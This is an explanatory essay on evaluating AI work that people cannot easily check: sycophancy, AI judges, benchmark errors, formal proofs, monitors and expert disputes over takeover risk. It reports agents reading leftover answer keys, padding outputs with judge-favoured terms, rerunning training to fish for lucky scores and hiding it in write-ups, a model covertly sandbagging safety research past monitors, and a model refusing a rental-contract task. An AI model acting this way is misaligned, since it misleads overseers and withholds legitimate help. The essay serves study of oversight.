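OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

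A change in weighting can have this effect even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and the user signal scores it 0.6 lower. If the user signal has 30% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.10. If it has 50%, the candid answer loses by 0.10. (These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights.)

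OpenAI's routine tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured flattery. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same approval that training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

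The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before a launch, and to let concerns like those of the expert testers block a release even when the measurements look good.

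This is strong evidence that more human feedback can make an evaluator worse, and that a test that shares the evaluator's bias can fail to detect this. It's much weaker evidence about work beyond human ability, because people can recognise flattery, unlike many of the wrong answers that fooled the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A few testers had sensed a problem before the launch. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

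### Agents that improved only their scores

Some companies also use AI judges to improve deployed agents. A model rewrites the agent's instructions, the agent tries a set of test cases, and the system keeps the new instructions if the judge's score improves. The agent's weights don't change, but the process still selects for whatever the judge scores highly. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such systems for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review.

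Wahi tuned the instructions for a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge gave exactly the reference score on 80% of them. With the same instructions, it matched the reference score on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Senior engineers had scored only the first 15, and a model tuned to imitate them had labelled the other 39. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the others, or 41%. Some of the drop may come from mistakes in the model's labels, so the 51.9% doesn't measure agreement with people. But the 80% was a poor guide to the judge's performance outside the tuning set.

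Rewriting the judge's grading criteria over four rounds didn't help. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, which Wahi considers the most effective change. That is five more directories out of 54, and only three more than with the original instructions. Each figure comes from a single run, so the improvement could partly be luck.

The search for better scores exposed several faults unrelated to the judge's preferences. In early tests on 47 contract cases, agents could read files left over from previous runs, including the expected answers, and scored 100%. Without those files, the same agent scored 68.1%. Wahi noticed because one case's answer key mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do. Wahi now deliberately includes cases that no honest analysis can pass, so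 that a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

Another agent's score for its reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after the system instructed it to fill its explanations with terms the judge rewarded, but the agent was no better at finding problems in documents. In a third case, a software bug had labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge marked this as a mistake. The system then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

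Wahi's remedy is to give mechanical checks priority over AI reviewers. These include limits on how much each revision can change, a check that the agent's output still has the right format, and a new test run after every revision. Over about 50 rounds, the checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of those had passed an AI reviewer, which could judge how a change read but couldn't predict its effect. All six lowered the test results, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

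The report covers one organisation's private systems, all running on one family of models, and most of its test sets had fewer than 20 cases. It shows that these failures happen in commercial use, but not how often. A person inspecting the work could have spotted most of them.

### When the experts' answers are wrong

Advanced physics comes closer to the limit of what people can check. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems with known answers from specialists. A leading expert would typically need up to a day to solve one without AI. In one problem, the solver has to find a paper about black holes in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and write a program to solve them. One of that paper's authors took about a day.

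The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Once these were corrected, the agent's answer was right in each of these cases. The researchers don't say how many there were.

Using the original solutions as a training reward would have penalised the model for correct physics. But the specialists could see their mistakes once they knew from the agent's answer where to look. So the case is also evidence that people can check work they failed to produce correctly themselves, at least when two answers disagree.

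When an agent makes the same mistake as the expert, nobody rechecks the answer. They are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, because the answers here are numbers that are hard to guess, but they could if both relied on the same faulty formula.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found similar problems on a much larger scale. Physicists audited six well-known sets of physics questions. These are the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol before and after they corrected or removed faulty questions, reference answers and grading:

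| Question set | Score before | Score after | Questions, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 100, 74 |
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 100, 87 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70, 54 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202, 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50, 49 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100, 82 |

The auditors reviewed 152 apparent failures on PRISM-Physics, PHYBench and UGPhysics, which draw on public exercises, and attributed only four to the model. Mechanical graders caused many of the rest. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18. A fully automatic reward can therefore still mark correct answers wrong.

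The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. For four of the six sets, the auditors checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and removed the faulty ones. They therefore caught errors that lowered the model's score but not errors that raised it. The result for CritPt is more convincing. The auditors worked out their own solutions to 56 of its questions, and the model scored 82.6% on these before anyone changed the wording. Most of the apparent failure on CritPt therefore came from the evaluation, not from badly worded questions or the model's physics.

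### Research with no answer key

A physicist can check a disputed calculation by redoing it, but there may be no similar way to check a research idea. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They judged whether each idea was new, feasible, likely to be true and worth adopting. AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, and giving the judges relevant literature or telling them to act as scientists barely improved agreement.

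A 14-billion-parameter reward model did much better after training on the scientists' ratings. It beat the leading general models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and valued probability over novelty. A reward model that imitates them well will presumably learn those preferences too. Without testing the ideas, nobody can tell which disagreements between the scientists and the AI judges were the AI judges' mistakes.

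The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. An evaluator who read only the write-up might have accepted the finding, since the mistake was in the set-up.

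*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, none of which met the standard for employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which fits Goel and colleagues' finding that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. If the models were used as judges in training, they could reward a policy for producing the weaker work. Epoch's staff could still tell which work was better, so the result is evidence about the limits of AI judges rather than human ones.

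People still need to inspect the work even when the goal is measurable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training method. The target was the improvement achieved by a recent paper that neither model had seen. Adjusted for training time, the better method achieved 15% of that improvement.

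Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances at a lucky score. Both wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. The agents in Anthropic's search for weak-to-strong methods had exploited random variation in a similar way. In both cases people caught it by examining how the agents had produced their scores, and Epoch's researchers had to check every result.

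*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes another way to evaluate research that has no mechanical check. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. Over six days, the agents completed all the engineering without help but didn't make substantial progress on the questions. The graders were unusually good judges because they had already worked on the questions themselves, but this also means the method can't be used on a question that no person has made progress on.

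### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a judge by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Each step of a Lean proof is explicit enough for a small program to check by fixed rules. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a confident tone or clever explanation makes no difference. By contrast, the learned verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which reads proofs in ordinary language, can overlook a gap.

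In 2026, AI systems used formal proofs to settle questions that people had failed to answer for decades. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version in Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard methods' approximate solutions is at least as hard as solving any problem in NP. Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, again with a proof checked in Lean, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Chandra and colleagues also cite AI solutions to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and a well-known conjecture about percolation, both with formal proofs.

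People could know these proofs were valid without being able to find or even follow them. The refutation is an especially good example because many results in computer science had assumed the hypothesis was true. An evaluator trained on experts' opinions might well have given a low score to any claim that the hypothesis was false, but Lean's check of the proof didn't depend on what anyone expected.

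People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. In ordinary arithmetic, if a − b is 0, then a and b are equal, but for Lean's natural numbers, 3 and 5 are a counterexample. A proof that the statement is false would pass the check but tell us nothing about ordinary subtraction.

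With the Exponential Time Hypothesis, much depends on how the formal statement defines running time. If the definition let an algorithm do unlimited work in one step, it would be trivial to prove that 3-SAT has a fast solution. An expert has to read that definition and any others it relies on, and check that the proof assumes no extra axioms, which Lean can list. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, and experts can understand them without understanding the proof. People therefore still have to judge what the question means, but they are much better placed to do that than to judge the proof.

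The check also doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where someone first has to propose a theory and choose a good question about it, then turn that question into a calculation with a definite answer. In their experience, current agents focus on details that people find uninteresting and are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem. They acknowledge that they can't measure this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

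### Which rewards rest on human judgement

Yang and colleagues classify rewards by where they come from. Their survey suggests this rough order, from the most reliance on human judgement of the policy's work to the least:

| Source of the reward | Where people come in | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person's verdict on each output | They judge every case | The person can't tell good work from bad |
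| A reward model or AI judge | They supply examples or criteria | The evaluator copies their mistakes or adds its own |
| A reference answer | They often write or check it | The answer is wrong, or the grader misreads a correct one |
| The result of an action, such as running code, winning a game or passing a proof checker | They choose the rules and what counts as success | The rules leave out something important |
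| The policy's own confidence, or agreement among its answers | They set the task but don't judge the answers | The policy is confidently wrong |

A reward can need less human judgement without being more reliable. Rewarding a policy's confidence requires no human verdicts but adds no outside evidence, whereas a proof checker needs no human verdict on the proof and gives a result that doesn't depend on what the policy believes. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become more vulnerable to shared mistakes and reward hacking as they rely less on independent evidence.

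Their survey lists creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions by AI agents as tasks whose results often can't be checked exactly. These tasks may have several good outcomes, and which is best can depend on context, people's preferences or effects that appear much later. The research plans, design work and scientific ideas in the studies above have the same problem. In medicine or social science, an experiment may eventually show whether an idea was right, but running one to provide a reward for every output would usually be too slow and expensive.

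Many subjects can be checked automatically only in part. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but a few tests won't show whether it is secure or easy to maintain. Wahi's code judge rated a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the service never released some of the memory it used and would crash under sustained load. A human expert rated it 1. A long enough load test could have exposed that fault automatically, but it could not have shown whether another engineer would find the code easy to understand.

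### Evaluating a model from its internal activity

Monitoring is another way to catch bad work, but it can also miss it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed a model covertly doing weaker work on safety research.

Some researchers hope to get independent evidence from a model's internal activity. If a model internally represents an answer as wrong but produces a persuasive argument for it, a monitor that reads this activity might detect the mismatch. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that tools for translating internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that the company already uses in production. His team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

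Researchers can test such a translation on cases where they already know what the model has worked out, but good results there wouldn't guarantee accuracy on harder cases, as with the two reporters in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Using the monitor's output as a training reward would add another risk, since the policy might learn to change the activity the monitor reads while behaving the same way.

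## What researchers expect and why they disagree

Nobody can yet measure how well an evaluator works on a system that has surpassed its human judges, so decisions about such systems depend partly on expert opinion. The experts know a great deal about how models behave in training, but several have a stake in the answer. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, co-founded Resolution, which studies how to align superhuman AI (make it do what people intend). Paul Christiano, who also helped invent debate, led the early work on learning from human comparisons and recently joined OpenAI's board. Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike work on alignment at Anthropic.

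Their opinions aren't independent either. Christiano has written papers with both Irving and Leike, and all three have worked at OpenAI, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. People who think the problem is easy are also less likely to spend a career on it.

### Whether the problem is within reach

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at ILIAD III, a conference on alignment theory. According to *Transcript*, by the forum user gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected "superalignment", the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors". Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

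Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as techniques. Even if a reliable method of oversight exists, it won't help if developers fail to find it in time or choose a cheaper one.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote for MIRI, argues that AI systems smarter than people are very likely to pursue the wrong goals. It predicts human extinction if anyone builds such systems with anything like current methods. It gives the example of Go, where AI systems went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A jump like that would leave very little time for plans in which each generation of AI helps supervise the next, because those plans need a period near human level when people can still catch mistakes.

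But progress outside games has been more uneven. GPT-6 Astra did far better on research problems in physics than on the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff. Researchers may therefore have more time to study systems that surpass people at some tasks but not others.

Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, but not because he trusts current methods. In June 2026, he told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the leading companies all plan some mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring. He thinks this could work, but knows of no strong argument that it will. He also thinks AI companies should already be slowing down, partly because the methods that work may be slower and more expensive.

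Irving's main worry is a "phase shift" once models pass human ability. Until then, people can judge and correct a model's work, but afterwards models increasingly supply the feedback for their own training, and none of today's data comes from that situation. When Reed objected that superhuman Go programs had caused no catastrophe, Irving replied that a program trained only to beat a fixed, weak opponent learns moves that work against that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. The successful programs avoided this because their opponents improved along with them, and because Go, unlike open-ended work, has rules that always determine who won.

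Irving has disagreed with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, about this since around 2018. By Irving's account, Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew more capable. Irving is less confident that good behaviour will generalise, partly because of Sparrow, a DeepMind model he worked on. Sparrow had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

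Sparrow was a weak model by current standards, and Reed suggested that more capable ones would generalise better. Irving accepts that they probably do, but points out that Claude Fable recently refused to help with his rental contract because it suspected a cyberattack. These two anecdotes show that good behaviour doesn't always carry over to a new kind of task, but they don't show how often it fails to, or whether failures become rarer quickly enough.

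According to Irving, the hope for scalable oversight is that a model that already behaves well enough will use its influence over its own training to become better. A perfectly aligned superintelligence could perhaps supervise its own earlier versions with today's algorithms. But developers have to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and nobody knows whether small faults will shrink or grow from one model to the next.

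Irving thinks obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find, could defeat any form of scalable oversight, including amplification and models that critique their own work. Today's experiments may not reveal the problem, because models cannot yet sustain an argument for more than a few turns. He says no one can yet prove that the methods in use would work for a superhuman model, even in a simplified setting. Existing theorems about debate, some of which he helped prove, apply only under conditions such as stable arguments.

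### Work that only looks good

When Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that people often can't tell whether an outcome is good, so training on their feedback produces work that looks good to them. He expected any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback to fail. He also expected such projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations, because work designed to please human raters will please investors and engineers too.

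Wentworth compared the problem to drafting a contract. A business owner knows what the business needs but not the law, while a lawyer knows the law but not the business. Together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert would, even if the lawyer is honest and helpful. The owner may not know enough to ask the right questions. People have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. Wentworth estimated an 80% chance that sandwiching would need major conceptual progress to work across many subjects.

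One reply was that an owner who spent a year studying the relevant law might do as well as the expert. That is too much effort for a single contract, but amplification aims for a similar result with less. Another reply was that few researchers had yet worked on the problem, so nobody knew whether it was easy or very hard.

The evidence since then partly supports Wentworth. Wen and colleagues trained models whose wrong answers became more convincing, and OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update went well because users liked it. In the first sandwiching experiment, by contrast, an assistant helped non-experts a great deal. But they saw the correct answers as they went along, and Wentworth and Cotra agreed that a real solution must use no data from experts. Wentworth's objection is also weaker against methods that don't rely only on approval, such as proof checkers.

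### Whether we have met the hard version yet

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes most current models as fairly well aligned. Hubinger is still worried because he thinks developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem, in which a person can read a record of what a model did and see what was wrong, so a developer can correct it and check again. With a system smarter than its supervisors, there may be no ground truth to check against. In November 2025, he thought this had "not really" happened yet. People could still understand long records, though reading them was tiring.

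Hubinger says something similar about models that behave well for the wrong reasons. Researchers have caught models pretending to be aligned, but those models wrote their plans in their visible reasoning or gave themselves away in artificial scenarios. More capable models may hide such motives better. He is still most concerned about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because it can reward gathering resources and influence. Two years earlier, he had given this a 20–25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem.

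Hubinger had estimated a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from pretraining alone producing a misaligned model, but lowered this to 1–5% after much larger models were trained without it happening. Some readers replied that he should have gone further, because the success of current methods is itself evidence about the hard cases. For instance, capable models haven't pursued goals as ruthlessly as some earlier arguments suggested. This is a fair point about the kind of system that training produces, but it is weaker evidence about oversight, because people could check most of the behaviour that these models learned.

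The AI proofs of 2026 came after Hubinger's essay and went beyond what people had managed for decades. They aren't a clear example of the hard version either, because Lean, a proof checker, checked the most important ones.

Hubinger puts much of his hope in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. A more capable model will be better at acting aligned during a test, but not necessarily better at avoiding the thought that it is being tested. This is a reason to expect internal monitoring to keep working for longer than judging outputs, though it doesn't show that researchers can read those thoughts accurately.

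### Combining methods that each get part of the way

In his 2024 talk, Leike proposed combining scalable oversight with generalisation. People would judge the tasks they can, AI assistants would help them judge harder ones, and the model would have to generalise from those judgements. The extreme alternative is to collect some human feedback and hope that the model has understood what people want. Leike was sceptical of this but thought researchers should test it.

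His evidence for the combination was mixed. His team at OpenAI trained a critic to find bugs in code, and it missed fewer bugs of the kind it had trained on. People judging programs were also more accurate on average with the critic's help, but the difference could have been due to chance.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write solutions that are easy to check. One version learned to solve school mathematics problems correctly, another learned to pass off wrong solutions as right, and a small model learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution became more accurate at judging the first version's work. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, people became less accurate. But the model trained to be checkable solved far fewer problems than it could have. If this loss in performance persists, developers in a race may not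 want to accept it.

Leike also argues that getting models to use their full ability would largely solve the problem of deception. If catching bad behaviour is easier than hiding it, a monitor that uses its full ability should catch an agent of similar size. He acknowledges that a model could behave well almost all the time and wait for a rare opportunity. His argument also doesn't account for monitors sharing an agent's blind spots, which Goel and colleagues' results on models making similar mistakes suggest can happen.

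Christiano seems less confident in the methods available now. Patel interviewed him in November 2026 and summarises his view in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few model generations, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

A combination of approaches may still have good odds, depending on whether they fail for different reasons. For illustration, if three approaches each had a 30% chance of being enough and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three would fail for the same reason, such as a mistake that people and models both make, the chance would stay at 30%.

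A few generations may not take long. Christiano told Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow, and that the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. These figures are his judgement, and there is no record of similar cases to test them against.

### Handing alignment research to AI

Most of these researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the remaining work. According to Patel, Christiano hopes AI will find the solution during a period of very rapid progress. Leike argues that people only need to align a system slightly more capable than themselves, well enough to trust its research, and can then use that system to align the next one. He thinks alignment research suits this plan because good research is easier to recognise than to produce.

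Bowkis and colleagues (2026) dispute the last step. As Chen and colleagues summarise the argument, an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets its errors go unnoticed. A safety plan would then be like the contract in Wentworth's example, in that the people approving it may not know what they failed to ask.

Chen and colleagues chose problems where this should matter less. In their 2026 study at Anthropic, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, training small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Like PGR, the agents' score on each benchmark was the share of a gap they closed, in this case the gap between the untrained model and perfect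 performance.

The researchers combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes a method for doing badly on any of them. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of about 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

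For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Giving them a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Much like Anthropic's April 2026 search for weak-to-strong methods, the study is good evidence that agents can search for methods quickly and cheaply when they have a reliable score to improve.

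It doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues, because their argument is about research without such a score. Suppose agents propose 150 methods and 15 of them work. A benchmark that accepts 80% of the good methods and 2% of the bad ones would accept 12 good methods and about 3 bad ones. Human reviewers who accept 80% of the good methods but 20% of the bad ones would accept 12 good methods and 27 bad ones. Faster agents would produce more accepted methods in both cases, but most of those the reviewers accepted would still be bad. If the agents also learned what persuades reviewers, the share of bad methods could rise.

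Even the measurable tasks needed several benchmarks, because the improvements the agents made when working with only one didn't generalise. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model as the judge, so they still have some of the problem the study was designed to avoid.

Irving proposes giving AI systems more of the theoretical work, because a program can check a proof. This would make the mathematics trustworthy, but people would still have to decide whether its assumptions describe a real model. Hubinger also supports automating alignment research, but thinks people must keep working on the hard parts themselves, because otherwise they won't know what to ask for or how to judge the results. He adds that the automated researcher must be aligned. OpenAI's experience with its monitors suggests that developers might not notice if it weren't.

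### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether good behaviour that models learn on work people can check carries over to work people can't check. Irving and Amodei have disagreed about this for years, and results from current models can't settle it if Irving is right about a phase shift. Experiments come closest to settling it when the model clearly surpasses its judges but the researchers know the answers.

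Leike and Wentworth disagree about whether people can recognise good alignment research that they couldn't have produced. This can be partly tested now. Leike suggests planting flaws in a model's work and measuring how many the judges find, though he warns that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. If judges missed most of the flaws that experts planted, that would count against his plan, but even if they found most of them, they might still miss flaws that no expert thought to plant.

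Whether debate works depends partly on how many important questions have arguments that hold up despite small mistakes, and on whether training leads models to find those arguments. Internal monitoring works only to the extent that a model's internal reasoning stays readable as the model becomes more capable, including after developers start training against the monitor.

The remaining dispute is about how much time developers will have. If AI systems stay near human level for years, developers can find failures, repair their evaluators and test the repairs before relying on them. If superintelligence arrives within a year, to which Christiano gives a one-in-three chance, they may get only a few attempts. Yudkowsky's doubts about institutions would then matter even if Irving found a method that works.
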